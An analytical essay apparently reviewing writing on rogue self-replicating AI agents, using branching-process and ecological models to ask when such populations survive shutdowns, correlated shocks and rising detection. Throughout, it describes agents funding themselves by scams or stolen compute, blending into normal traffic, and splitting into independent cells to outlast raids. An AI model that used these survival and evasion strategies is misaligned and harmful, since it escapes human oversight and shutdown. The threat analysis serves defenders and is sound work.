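*Personality Self-Replicators* (Egg Syntax, March 2026) considers text-file agents that call a company's model. Unlike METR's agents, these need neither stolen or published weights nor much hardware, so Egg Syntax expects them to appear sooner and at a lower level of ability.

Egg Syntax considers copying trivial and getting money harder. After using up free hosting and any credit card a careless user had left it, the agent would have to raise funds through gig work, scams, cryptocurrency tokens or donations. Many early attempts by agents to fund themselves were failing and some were succeeding, though Egg Syntax warns that hype makes it hard to tell how well they were doing.

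Such an agent would be hard to shut down, first because it would be hard to notice. It uses few resources and looks like any other web application that sends requests to a model. In the comments, Egg Syntax notes that model providers together process tens of trillions of tokens a day, and that successful agents would try to blend in. Ngo's argument that labour makes agents visible is weaker here, because each copy is small and doesn't need a building full of GPUs.

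Egg Syntax nevertheless put the chance that these agents would cause serious harm in 2026 below 20%, excluding scams started by people. The main reason was that the agents depended on hosted models. Openly available models were still bad at long tasks, so the few companies with good enough models had a very powerful way to intervene. Even a population with thousands of copies in hundreds of places can therefore depend on the decisions of three or four firms.

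One commenter replied that there was a 50% chance such replicators would appear by the end of 2026. Another, who ran an OpenClaw agent for research, found that it was passive and constantly asked for permission, and thought that the models clever enough to replicate weren't inclined to. They expected this to change within six to nine months, when open models would catch up with the best models of that spring and people could remove their safeguards. A third doubted that agents could get through the internet's defences against bots, and expected a period of failed attempts from which defenders could learn.

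The commenter who gave even odds also made the most explicit argument that a population can survive the loss of individual copies. Today's agents are bad at holding on to their money. Suppose a parent has one ether, a unit of cryptocurrency, which buys about 500 million tokens of model use. It can give everything to one child or split it among a hundred, enough for about 5 million tokens each. If someone tricks one of the hundred out of its funds, the other 99 can carry on, unless the same trick works on them too.

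Splitting money among many children can turn a declining population into a growing one. If a parent funded one child richly and that child had a 50% chance of becoming self-supporting, the parent would leave 0.5 successors on average. If it split the same money among a hundred children, each with a 3% chance, it would leave three on average, even though 97% of the children would fail. Splitting the money a hundred ways increases the average number of successors whenever it cuts each child's chance of success by less than a hundredfold. It doesn't help if a single countermeasure works against every child.

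### The argument in five premises

Together, these writers supply an argument with five premises, but none of them states it in this form or commits to all five.

1. The average unit makes more than one working copy before it ends (R is above 1). Segerie assumes that this follows once an agent can pay for its own hardware. METR's authors think nothing decisive rules it out and disagree about the least capable agents. Egg Syntax thinks copying is easy and leaves the earnings open. The commenter with the hundred children states the condition almost exactly, as a replicator that reproduces faster than it "dies".

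2. There are enough founders for at least one lineage to get past its risky early days. Segerie relies on the fact that anyone can relaunch a published model. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario that branches off from the forecast *AI 2027*, has many people releasing agents on purpose, often with starting money. Founders could also come from inside the AI companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an assessment that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. None of these writers works out how many founders would be enough, which depends on R and on how unevenly copies are spread among units.

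3. Units, or at least cells, fail independently. Wijk commits to this and treats it as something the agents would have to achieve. The commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* makes it a condition. Egg Syntax in effect denies it for early agents, since they would rely on the same few model providers.

4. The copying and death rates hold as the population grows. Almost nobody believes this. Segerie expects a plateau, Wijk expects hardware to become harder to get, and Ngo expects detection to rise with size. Crawley and Tanaka do assume that a constant fraction of units is lost in each period, but they adopt it to keep their model simple and note that larger populations could face more detection.

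5. Copies are as able as their parents, or improve. *The AI Risk Spectrum* contains the strongest version, in which copies that evade detection or earn money better will displace the others. Segerie argues much the same, though he conceded to Ngo that evolution is slow compared with deliberate design and said he was relying on the open-source community to improve the agents. Egg Syntax also expects selection to favour agents that spread well, within the limits of the model they run on, but replied to a more alarmed reader that plenty of evolutionary lineages go extinct. How the average altered copy compares with its parent was, to Egg Syntax, an open question.

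Persistence requires only a weaker version of the fourth premise. Growth can stop at a thousand units or a million without ending the population, provided R rises above 1 again whenever numbers fall. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* describes a population that persists in this way. Governments remove the most harmful agents first, and they can't remove all of them without closing most data centres. The rogue population reaches about 100,000 in November 2026 and about a million in early 2027. The scenario's author says in the comments that hardware needs would limit the population to a few million at most.

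The figures in this forecasting scenario are invented, and they aren't evidence about whether copying alone could sustain a population. Most of the scenario's rogue agents exist to earn money, many of them for the people who launched them, and states and private individuals keep launching more. Newly launched agents could account for much of the rise in numbers, as with OpenClaw's early growth.

### What a unit must earn

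Segerie's break-even point of a dollar an hour is too low for replication. An agent that earns exactly what its hardware costs can keep running but can't pay for a copy. Its copying rate is zero, and an accident or a police raid will eventually shut it down.

Suppose a unit earns e dollars a day and costs c dollars a day to run, and starting a copy takes K dollars. K covers the set-up and a reserve for the copy to live on until it earns, and it is lost when the unit ends. If the unit spends its whole surplus on copies, its copying rate is

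λ = (e − c)/K

Dividing by the death rate gives R = (e − c)/(μK), which is above 1 only if

e > c + μK

So a unit has to earn its running cost plus a daily share of the cost of replacing itself, and that share grows as units' lives get shorter. With Segerie's price, c is $24 a day. Suppose K is $240, or ten days of running costs, and the average unit lasts 30 days before something other than running out of money ends it. A unit then needs more than $32 a day. If the average life is ten days, it needs more than $48, and if it is three days, it needs more than $104, over four times the running cost. A unit earning $40 a day would have an R of 2 with a 30-day average life and 0.67 with a ten-day one.

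Shutdowns therefore raise the income that a population needs, even when defenders don't reduce its earnings. The copies that succeed also have to earn enough to cover those that fail. In the all-or-nothing case, the one agent in ten that succeeds must earn 12 × $240, or $2,880, on top of its running costs. To cover both over a 30-day life, it would have to earn $120 a day, or $5 an hour.

Competition could also shrink the surplus. A commenter under Segerie's post argued that companies would run the same kinds of agents legally, and would keep adding more as long as each one made a profit. This would push down the price of what agents sell, or push up the price of computing power, until agents earned little more than their computing costs. The surplus e − c, and therefore the copying rate, would then be close to zero for any rogue agent that sells ordinary services and pays for its hardware.

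Theft avoids this squeeze. An agent on a hijacked machine has no running cost, and an agent that commits fraud doesn't compete on price with honest firms, which is one reason the business email example matters to METR's case. Agents that steal their computing power can copy themselves only as often as they can break into a suitable machine, and c and K hardly matter. Crime probably also raises μ, since it gives police and victims a reason to look for the agents.

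## Failures that hit many copies at once

The formula q^n, which implies that a large population is nearly safe from extinction, holds only if units fail independently. Suppose a population has 1,000 units and each has a 5% chance of ending in a given week. If they fail independently, about 50 end that week, give or take seven, and the chance that all 1,000 end together is negligible. Suppose instead that all the units run on one company's servers, and each week the company has a 5% chance of finding and deleting them all. Each unit still has a 5% chance of ending that week, and the average loss is still 50, but there is a 95% chance of losing none and a 5% chance of losing all 1,000.

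A model of the average population size gives the same curve whether losses come one at a time or all at once. The growth equation that Crawley and Tanaka use, for example, describes the expected number of units. A large population averages out chance events that affect units individually, but not those that affect every unit together.

### Good periods and bad periods

Shared conditions can matter even when they aren't fatal. A new security measure may make copying harder for every unit for a month, and a newly discovered software flaw may make it easier. Smith and Wilkinson (1969), in *On Branching Processes in Random Environments*, choose the conditions for each generation at random. All the units in a generation face the same conditions, and given those conditions they copy themselves and fail independently. Each generation therefore has its own reproduction number R.

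Smith and Wilkinson proved that extinction is certain if the average of log R is zero or less, again except in the trivial case of exactly one copy per unit. If the average is above zero, the lineage has some chance of surviving, as long as the average of log(1 − p₀) is finite, where 1 − p₀ is the chance that a unit makes at least one copy. Athreya and Karlin (1971), in *On Branching Processes with Random Environments*, extended the theory to conditions that can persist, where one bad generation makes another more likely to follow. Keiding (1974), in *Extinction and exponential growth in random environments*, pointed out that the ecologists Lewontin and Cohen had arrived at an equivalent condition.

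Logarithms are useful here because population growth multiplies from one generation to the next. Given the conditions in each generation, one founder leaves on average R₁ × R₂ × … × R_t units in generation t, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of the separate logarithms. Over many generations, the sum comes close to t times the average of log R. If that average is negative, the product shrinks towards zero, and so does the chance that any unit is still running. If the average is exactly zero, the sum rises and falls without limit, and eventually falls so low that the lineage dies out.

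Suppose that R is 3 in good generations and 0.25 in bad ones, and that the two are equally likely. The lineage is certain to die out even though the average of R is 1.625, well above 1, because the average of log R is (ln 3 + ln 0.25)/2, or about −0.14. One good generation and one bad one together multiply the population by 3 × 0.25, or 0.75. Ten of each leave about 0.06 units per founder.

Yet the average over all possible runs of twenty generations is 1.625^20, or about 16,500 units per founder. Nearly all of that comes from a few very lucky runs. A run of twenty good generations has a chance of about one in a million, but it leaves 3.5 billion units and accounts for a fifth of the average. To avoid shrinking, the population needs about 56% of generations to be good, but over a long time the share settles at 50%. Extra founders only delay extinction. A million of them would typically fall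 to about one unit after roughly a hundred generations.

If each unit drew its own conditions, 1.625 would be the relevant number, because in a large generation about half the units would do well and their copies would more than replace the losses of the rest. Real conditions usually lie between fully shared and fully separate. Comets and Yoshida (2009), in *Branching Random Walks in Space-Time Random Environment*, study particles that wander over a grid and share conditions only with others at the same place and time. They show that such a population is at least as likely to survive as one whose members all share one set of conditions, and at most as likely as one whose members each draw their own. It can sometimes survive even when fully shared conditions would make extinction certain.

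When conditions change over calendar time rather than from one generation to the next, the growth rate λ − μ should be averaged over time, because a population multiplies by e^((λ − μ)h) in h days. Schinazi (2014), in *Does random dispersion help survival?*, proves a version of this in which the copying rate changes at random times for the whole population. Suppose λ is 0.5 and μ is 1/3 per day on ordinary days, and a crackdown raises μ to 1 for every unit. The population grows at a rate of 1/6 per day on ordinary days and shrinks at 1/2 per day during crackdowns, so it dies out if crackdowns take up more than a quarter of the time. Averaging R, which is 1.5 on ordinary days and 0.5 during crackdowns, would give the wrong threshold of half the time.

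### Losing every unit at once

A shock that ends every copy gives R = 0 for that period, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the average of log R is also minus infinity. Any fixed, nonzero chance of such a shock in each period therefore makes eventual extinction certain, however fast the population grows beforehand.

If a total shock has a 5% chance of happening each week, the population has a 0.95^52, or 6.9%, chance of avoiding one for a year. This is an upper limit on its chance of surviving the year, since it might also die out in the ordinary way, and the limit is the same for ten units as for ten million. With λ = 0.5 and μ = 1/3, the formula for independent failures gives a hundred running units about a two in a billion billion chance of extinction. The weekly risk of a total shock raises this to at least 93% within a year. The average population size still triples every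 week, because the few populations that escape grow so large.

Dividing the population into cells, groups of units that one event can end together, helps if a shock can reach only one cell. Suppose five cells each have an independent 5% weekly chance of being wiped out, and no cell ever replaces another. Each cell's chance of lasting a year is 0.95^52, or about 6.9%, so the chance that at least one is left is 1 − (1 − 0.069)^5, or about 30%.

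| Number of cells | At least one left after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 30% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 38% | 3.3% |

A population of a hundred cells, within the "dozens or hundreds" that Wijk had in mind, will almost certainly survive the first year but will probably be gone by the end of the second. The last cell survives for about two years on average, compared with 20 weeks for a population of one. Since these cells never start new ones, their reproduction number is zero, and extra cells add relatively little time.

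### Cells that found new cells

If cells can start other cells, the cells themselves form a branching process. A cell dies when a shock wipes it out, and its reproduction number is the average number of working cells it founds before then. Treating the 5% weekly chance of a shock as a constant death rate of 0.05 per week gives cells an average lifetime of 20 weeks, so they persist only if each founds more than one new cell in that time on average. If each founds one every ten weeks on average, the reproduction number is 2, a single cell's line dies out with probability 1/2, and five cells have about a 97% chance of leaving a line that never dies out.

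The population needs to pass this threshold as well as the one for units. Even if units multiplied quickly inside every cell, the population would eventually die out if the average cell founded only 0.9 others before it failed.

The threshold for cells can also be easier to pass than it looks. Schinazi models colonies that each draw their own copying rate, keep it for a random time and then break up, with every surviving member founding a new colony under fresh conditions. He shows that the founders form an ordinary branching process, so the population can survive if each colony leaves more than one new founder on average. For example, if units can't copy themselves in nine colonies out of ten, and each unit in the tenth makes two copies per average lifetime, the overall average is 0.2 copies per lifetime. A population that shared the same changing conditions would then certainly die out.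 With separate colonies, it can survive if the average colony stays together for more than 0.8 of an average unit lifetime, because the few colonies that can grow then have enough time to do so before they break up.

Alsmeyer and Gröttrup (2015), in *Branching within branching I*, examine both levels together, using dividing cells that carry parasites. The average number of infected cells after n generations equals m^n times the chance that the parasites last n generations along one randomly chosen line of descent, where m is the average number of daughter cells per cell. If cells double every generation, parasites could vanish each generation from 40% of the lines that still carry them, and the average number of infected cells would still grow by a fifth per generation, even though nearly every individual line would eventually lose its parasites.

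Dispersal has drawbacks that Schinazi's model leaves out. In *Colonization and Collapse*, Machado, Roldán-Correa and Schinazi (2015) again found that dispersal helps when the model ignores space, but *Dispersion as a survival strategy* (2016) shows that it doesn't always help. *Extinction time in growth models subject to geometric catastrophes* (2021) describes the trade-off. A population split into n colonies faces n times as many catastrophes as a single colony, and each catastrophe is more likely to wipe out a small colony than a large one, but the population has several chances to survive.

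Survivors of a catastrophe may also end up in the same place. *Catastrophe-dispersion models in random and varying environments across generations* (de Lima and Machado, 2026) compares several rules for how survivors settle. If ten survivors each pick one of ten sites at random, they occupy only 6.5 sites on average, and in the model each site has room for one founder. AI agents that chose the same hosting company could all keep running, but they would together add only one cell, because the company could remove them all at once.

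### What copies of one AI have in common

Copies made by the same method share most of their vulnerabilities. For each of the main ones, the table gives an event that could end many units and what a cell would need to escape it.

| Shared among copies | Event that could end many units | What would separate the cells |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A trick or situation that the model always handles badly | A different model |
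| Model provider | The company blocks the agents' requests | Another provider, or a model on the agents' own hardware |
| Agent software | Defenders exploit a flaw in the common framework | A different framework |
| Payment routes | A payment firm freezes linked accounts | Unconnected accounts and identities |
| Detectable signature | A filter learns to recognise the agents' files or traffic | Different code and different habits |

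Copies with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes, even when they run on different machines. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents on the same base model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs, so extra agents may provide a much smaller safety margin than they would if they failed independently.

Using different models helps, but it doesn't make failures independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, asked coding agents to write the same missile-launch decision program, using 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed a first screening and then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, against about 115 expected if they failed independently. The shared errors clustered in a few hard or ambiguous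 parts of the specification. The 1986 experiment that this one repeated had found the same pattern among human programmers.

Even so, when Ron and colleagues let three varied programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios made no errors. These results can't be applied directly to rogue agents, because an input that makes a program fail is a much milder event than a police raid. But they suggest that varied models would fail together more often than if their failures were independent, and much less often than identical copies would.

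*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that a set of models can be less diverse than its number of providers or model families suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they have come to process information in similar ways. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, populations made up of the models best able to replicate would also be the hardest to diversify.

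*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper on fleets of agents in finance, treats a jailbreak, a faulty update or a universal prompt injection (a planted instruction that works on every agent) as a common shock that a larger fleet does not dilute. It recommends separating agents into segments and varying their models. But it also proves that agents' reactions to one another can create a common risk even when their models differ and their shocks are independent, if the strength of those reactions changes with conditions. Rogue cells that watched each other and all fled to the same host after a raid would be an example.

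### What independence would cost

Some risks will reach every cell whatever it does, and they limit the population's chance of survival. If a fifth of the 5% weekly risk comes from causes common to all cells, there is a 1% chance each week that every cell is lost. The chance of lasting a year then can't exceed 0.99^52, or 59%, no matter how many cells there are or how quickly they found new ones.

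Separate hosting is probably the easiest protection to arrange, since agents could rent servers from different companies in different countries. It protects against a raid, an outage or a host that notices the agents. But the copies would still share weights and habits, and text-file agents would still call the same few companies' models. Also changing the model might mean using a weaker one, with a lower copying rate or a higher death rate.

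Making copies independent also takes money and time. The earlier unit earns $40 a day, spends $24 on running costs, lasts 30 days and pays $240 for each copy, so its R is 2. If giving every copy a new identity, a new host and a different configuration tripled the price to $720, R would fall to 0.67 and the population would die out. The extra preparation would also lower R by lengthening the set-up delay.

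But not every copy has to be independent. A cell of ten such units has a surplus of $160 a day, or $22,400 over the 20 weeks that an average cell lasts. Founding two separate cells in that time, at $720 each, would use about 6% of the surplus and leave the rest for cheap copies inside the cell. Shocks to whole cells are rarer than failures of single units, so new cells can be founded less often than units are copied. This stops working if founding a cell costs far more. At $7,200 each, two new cells would take 64% of the surplus, R inside the cell would drop to about 0.7, and the cells would shrink and die out.

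Founding a new cell may weaken the separation between cells. The parent has to pay for the new machine, send it files and perhaps log in to it, and each step can leave a record that leads investigators from one cell to the next. Cells that never contact each other are harder to trace, but they can't replace one another when they fail.

### When some units always get away

A fair objection to the total-shock model is that complete elimination is rare. Some computer worms have kept spreading for years after defenders learned how to stop them. A raid that removes 99% of units is very different from one that removes all of them, because the logarithm of 0.01 is about −4.6 and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

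Suppose that each week there is a 5% chance of a shock that removes 99% of the units. This lowers average weekly log growth by 0.05 × 4.6, or 0.23. A population with λ = 0.5 and μ = 1/3 has log growth of 1.17 a week between shocks, far more than the shocks remove. With a one-day set-up delay, the same population's log growth is only about 0.13 a week, which is less than the shocks remove, so extinction is certain.

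If some units can escape a raid, larger populations are again more likely to survive. At the example rates, the lineage of each escaped unit has a 2/3 chance of dying out. If a raid catches each of 1,000 units with a 99% chance, about ten escape on average, and the raid has about a 4% chance of leading to extinction. For 100 units, that chance is about 72%.

A raid may not take a fixed share of the copies, either. De Lima and Machado describe a kind of catastrophe in which losses pass from one member to the next, with a fixed chance of stopping each time. Investigators might similarly follow a trail from agent to agent until they lose it. If the trail has a 10% chance of ending at each agent, it takes in ten agents on average. It would wipe out a group of ten about 39% of the time and a group of a hundred about three times in 100,000.

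Whether a single shock could realistically destroy every copy depends on what the copies share. Such shocks are plausible for agents that all call one company's model. For agents running open-weight models on scattered machines, it is more realistic to assume that some copies always escape. A total loss is still possible for them, but when it happens matters more than the fact that it eventually will. If the chance were one in a thousand per week, a population would have a 95% chance of avoiding a total loss for a year and a 59% chance of avoiding one for ten years.

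## When population size changes the odds

The calculations so far use the same copying and death rates for ten units as for ten million. Real rates could depend on population size. Agents that pool what they learn might find copying easier in large groups, but a large group might also run out of machines or attract more attention.

Crawley and Tanaka begin with units that work alone. They divide time into intervals, each long enough for one attempt at adding units. Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ is the average number of units a success adds, and μ is the share of the population that ends during an interval. (This μ is a death rate per interval rather than per day.) A population of N units gains κpN units per interval on average and loses μN, so it grows if p is above μ/κ, whatever its size. This is the usual condition that the reproduction number R, here κp/μ, must be above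 1. For example, if a success adds one unit and a fifth of the units end in each interval, the population grows when more than a fifth of attempts succeed.

### A threshold created by teamwork

Now suppose that all N units work together on one attempt per interval. They might split up the search for a way into other people's computers and share whatever they find. The chance of success, p(N), depends on the size of the group. If the attempt succeeds, each member can use the result to start κ more units, which adds κN in all. The population grows if p(N) is above μ/κ.

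To get a formula for p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Searching one step deeper multiplies the number of paths to check, so it takes several times as much work. They assume that each extra step of depth solves a constant fraction of the cases that are still unsolved, and that N units do N times as much useful work as one. Together these assumptions give

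p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success chance of a reference group of N_ref units, such as the largest group a laboratory has tested. The collaboration gain, β, determines how quickly the chance of failure falls as the group grows. Each doubling of the group multiplies that chance by 2^(−β).

The critical population size, N_crit, is the size at which gains and losses balance. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ and rearranging gives (N/N_ref)^β = (1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ), so

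N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents. At 16 agents, 10% of attempts succeed, μ/κ is 0.20 and β is 0.035. The fraction in the formula is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035 gives about 28.9, and multiplying by 16 gives a critical size of about 463. The laboratory would measure an R of 0.5, too low for the population to sustain itself. The same agents would have an R of 1.1 in a group of 1,000 and 1.4 in a group of 10,000, even though no individual agent had become more capable.

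A threshold of this kind exists only if κ is larger than μ. Otherwise the population shrinks even if every attempt succeeds. There is also no threshold if a small group succeeds often enough to grow, because teamwork then only speeds up the growth.

### The Allee effect

Ecologists have known about this sort of threshold since the 1930s. In 1932 W. C. Allee and E. S. Bowen reported that goldfish in water containing toxic colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. An Allee effect is any tendency for growth per individual to fall as a population becomes small. *Demographic stochasticity and extinction in populations with Allee effect* (Méndez, Assaf and colleagues, 2018) lists several causes. Animals in small populations may struggle to find mates or food, raise fewer young and defend themselves less well against predators.

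An Allee effect is weak if small populations grow slowly but still grow, and strong if they shrink below some critical size. The simplest equation for the strong kind, which goes back to the mathematician Vito Volterra, is

dN/dt = aN(1 − N/K)(N/A − 1)

where a is a positive constant, A is the critical size and K, which is larger than A, is the size that the environment can support. If N is between A and K, both brackets are positive and the population grows towards K. If N is below A, the last bracket is negative and the population declines to zero. Crawley and Tanaka's population also has a critical size, but no K, so above the threshold it grows without limit.

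Ecologists have found it hard to show how common Allee effects are in nature, mainly because small populations are difficult to find and study. *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar* calls the evidence very poor, whereas *Allee effects and resilience in stochastic populations* describes the effects as widespread, if not common. They aren't universal. In *Insect population dynamics under Wolbachia-induced cytoplasmic incompatibility*, researchers started laboratory populations of a fruit fly with one to a hundred pairs. None died out, and those that started with a single pair grew fastest. Whether AI agents would resemble the goldfish or the flies depends on how much copying benefits from teamwork, which nobody has measured.

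### How much the threshold depends on its assumptions

The figure of 463 is an illustration, and Crawley and Tanaka say their model isn't meant to make precise predictions. The figure is also extremely sensitive to β, because the formula raises a number to the power 1/β.

They estimated β from results that OpenAI published for its GPT-5.6 Sol model working in groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents at five levels of reasoning effort. One of the two tests, SEC-Bench Pro, which asks agents to write a working exploit for a known software flaw, gave values of β from 0.025 to 0.069. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the critical size would be about 1,780 at the low end and about 88 at the high end. The other test, BrowseComp, which consists of difficult web searches, gave values from 0.113 to 0.328, which would put the critical size between 23 and 45.

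Neither test measures whether agents can add working units to a population. Each estimate also rests on three group sizes, and Crawley and Tanaka warn that many other curves would fit three points and give very different predictions for larger groups. They cite other work in which success rises roughly with the logarithm of effort or the number of agents, including a study in which groups of up to 1,024 agents had to reproduce software. These results support the general shape of p(N) but don't give a value of β for copying.

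Larger groups may also waste effort. On SEC-Bench Pro, total output in tokens grew with roughly the 0.54th power of the number of agents, so 16 agents produced about four and a half times as much text as one. Token counts are only a rough measure of useful work, but they suggest that useful work may grow more slowly than the group. In an example from Crawley and Tanaka, it grows with the 0.72nd power of the number of agents, which raises the critical size from 463 to about 1,710. If useful work instead levels off because all messages pass through one coordinator, a critical size exists only if β is large enough. The minimum in their example is about 0.026, slightly above the lowest β from SEC-Bench Pro.

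The assumption that a joint success adds units in proportion to N is at least as important. It fits a method for breaking into a common type of server, which every member can reuse, but not a stolen password that opens one company's machines, because a group of a thousand gets no more machines from it than a group of ten. Suppose each success opens 1,000 machines, whatever the size of the group, and a fifth of the units end in each interval. With the p(N) of the example, even a single unit would then gain more than it loses on average, and the population would settle at about 1,120 units, where gains equal losses. Larger groups would still succeed more often, but there would be no critical size. Real break-ins would probably fall between these two cases, with some methods working on many targets and others on only one.

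### Chance on both sides of the line

Crawley and Tanaka's equation tracks averages, so it gives no probability of extinction. A population just above the critical size can still die out by chance, and one just below it can recover by chance. *Allee effects in stochastic populations* (2002) shows that once chance is included, the critical size is no longer a sharp boundary. If we plot the probability that a population falls to some low size before reaching some high one against its starting size, the critical size is the curve's inflection point.

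The width of this uncertain zone depends on how units start and end. Suppose first that they do so one at a time, independently, at the average rates in the example. A standard approximation then gives a population of 400 about a one in eight chance of taking off. The chance is about even at 463 units, 82% at 520 and 99% at 600. The outcome would also take a long time to become clear. If κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, a population of 520 grows by only about 0.3% per interval on average.

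But units don't arrive one at a time in this model. The whole population makes one attempt per interval, which either succeeds for everyone or fails for everyone. A joint attempt is therefore a shared condition like the good and bad periods in Smith and Wilkinson's theory, and what matters for a typical population is the average of the logarithm of growth. With κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, a success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.8. The average logarithm is zero when

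p·ln(1.8) + (1 − p)·ln(0.8) = 0

which gives p ≈ 0.275, compared with the 0.20 that the average population needs. The example's agents reach a success rate of 27.5% only at about 7,800 units.

Between 463 and 7,800 units, the average over many populations grows while a typical population shrinks. For example, a group of 1,000 units succeeds in about 22% of intervals, or roughly two out of nine. Two successes and seven failures would leave it with about 680 units, while the average over many such groups would be around 1,200. This range is much narrower if attempts are frequent and each success adds few units. If each success added a tenth as many units and the losses per interval were a tenth as large, a typical population would start to grow at about 615 units.

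*Pushed beyond the brink* (2014) notes that researchers widely believe populations with a strong Allee effect to be especially vulnerable to environmental changes, because a bad period can push them below the critical size. If a raid removed 96% of a population of 10,000, the remaining 400 units would almost certainly recover with an R of 1.5 and no threshold, but would probably dwindle in Crawley and Tanaka's example.

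### When growth gets harder with size

Crawley and Tanaka keep κ and μ fixed but note that κ could fall as machines, passwords or recruitable systems become scarce. Detection could also raise μ in large populations, as Ngo argued.

Modest changes in detection can remove the growth in the example. Suppose the share of units lost rises linearly with population size, doubling from its level in a tiny group by 10,000 units. Gains then exceed losses only between about 870 and 2,000 units. Smaller populations shrink, and larger ones shrink back towards 2,000. If the loss share doubles by 5,000 units instead, no population of any size grows. This happens because teamwork brings small and diminishing returns. In the example, doubling the success rate from 10% to 20% takes nearly thirty times as many agents.

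Congestion has a similar effect. In a version Crawley and Tanaka consider, coordinating extra units eventually takes more work than those units contribute, and useful work peaks at 1,500 units. With the other numbers unchanged, populations grow only if they have between about 760 and 2,610 units. They point out that this applies only if congestion is unavoidable. A group that could leave surplus members idle or divide into independent teams would reach a plateau instead.

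Limits to growth make eventual extinction certain, as weak competition between units does, even when units gain nothing from teamwork. Jagers and Zuyev (2020), in *Populations in environments with a soft carrying capacity are eventually extinct*, prove this for a very wide range of populations that, on average, don't grow once they exceed some size K. The population can exceed K for a while, but the chance that its next change is a single death must always be at least some fixed positive number ε, however small.

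The proof uses the fact that a population above K always falls back below it eventually. Each time it does, it has at most K − 1 members, and the chance that the next K − 1 changes are all single deaths is at least ε^(K − 1). That chance may be tiny, but the population faces it on every return, so over an unlimited number of returns, one must end in extinction.

### How long the wait can be

Eventual extinction is little comfort if it takes a million years. The waiting time can be calculated for a population that runs short of machines. Suppose there are M suitable machines, each with room for one unit, and units try to copy themselves to machines chosen at random. As more machines are occupied, more attempts fail, so the copying rate falls from λ towards zero. The population settles where copying and death balance, at M(1 − 1/R) units, with R measured when nearly all machines are free. For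 this case Ovaskainen and Meerson (2010), in *Stochastic models of population extinction*, give the average time to extinction when M is large:

T ≈ R/(μ(R − 1)²) × √(2π/M) × e^(bM), where b = ln R − 1 + 1/R

With λ = 0.5 and μ = 1/3 per day, R is 1.5 and the population settles at a third of the number of machines. Doubling the number of machines roughly squares the exponential factor. The table compares this case with one in which machines are plentiful but the death rate rises with the number of units until it equals the copying rate at the same population size.

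| Units at the level where the population settles | Average wait if machines run short | Average wait if detection rises |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | about 17 years | about 5 years |
| 50 | about 500 years | about 100 years |
| 100 | about 18 million years | about 950,000 years |

A population limited by rising detection goes extinct sooner than one limited by a shortage of machines, because its size fluctuates more. Once the population levels off, each agent makes a copy or ends more often than it would under a machine shortage, and this faster turnover causes the larger fluctuations.

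The waits are long because any population below the settled level has an R above 1 and tends to climb back, so it dies out only through an unlikely run in which deaths outpace copying all the way down. *On the Establishment, Persistence, and Inevitable Extinction of Populations* (Hamza, Jagers and Klebaner, 2014) divides the life of such a population into stages. If the population survives its risky start, it grows to around K in a time proportional to the logarithm of K. It then stays near K for a time that is exponential in K, and its final decline is short again. If each individual leaves either two offspring or none, the paper's formula shows that a population around a K of 1,000 takes at least 33,000 generations on average to fall to half that size. At one generation a day, that is about 90 years, and the real wait may be far longer.

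During the long middle stage, the population is in a quasi-stationary state. Its size fluctuates around a fixed level, and its daily chance of dying out stays the same however long it has lasted. If extinction takes 17 years on average, the chance is about 6% in any year. Watching the population for a decade during this stage would not distinguish it from one that could last forever.

These enormous waits depend on stable conditions and independent failures. According to Ovaskainen and Meerson, if conditions vary strongly but quickly for the whole population, the average wait grows only as a power of K. Doubling K then multiplies the wait by a fixed factor instead of squaring it. If bad conditions last much longer than the population needs to recover, population size makes almost no difference, just as with total shocks. Hamza and colleagues likewise conclude that trends and changing environments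 are the real danger to populations of a few thousand. For AI agents, these would include new security measures, withdrawn models and rising hardware prices.

### What many founders are worth

Under the q^n rule, each extra founder helps by the same factor wherever it starts. Size-dependent rates break this rule in different ways.

If copying depends on teamwork, founders help only if they work together. In the example, 1,000 founders working as one group succeed about 22% of the time, above the 20% needed for the average population to grow. If they split into ten separate teams of 100, each team succeeds less than 16% of the time, and all ten tend to shrink. Biologists see a similar distinction when species arrive in new places. *Ecological and genetic effects of introduced species on their native competitors* (2012) mentions a study of water fleas in which the number of arriving groups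 multiplied by the size of each group predicted well whether the species persisted. Under an Allee effect, however, many small groups can fare very differently from a few large ones.

By the same calculation, the separate cells that Wijk described will tend to die out by themselves if they are below the critical size, because they can't pool discoveries. Sharing discoveries would need a channel that defenders could trace or block. Agents that gain a lot from teamwork may therefore find it hard to keep their failures independent while copying themselves at a high rate.

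Scarce machines and rising detection also limit the value of extra founders. A few dozen may be enough to get past the early risk of extinction, and after that the population's lifespan depends on the size at which it settles. In an environment that supports 33 units, a population of a thousand founders would soon fall to about 33 and then last about as long as if it had started there. Where detection rises with size, a large launch could even hurt the population's chances of persisting, if the investigators it attracts stay on the case after the numbers have fallen.

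### Testing larger groups

Crawley and Tanaka are concerned that tests of small groups couldn't reveal a critical population size, though they don't claim that any current population is near one. They note that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, but its published results for groups on security tasks stop at 16 agents.

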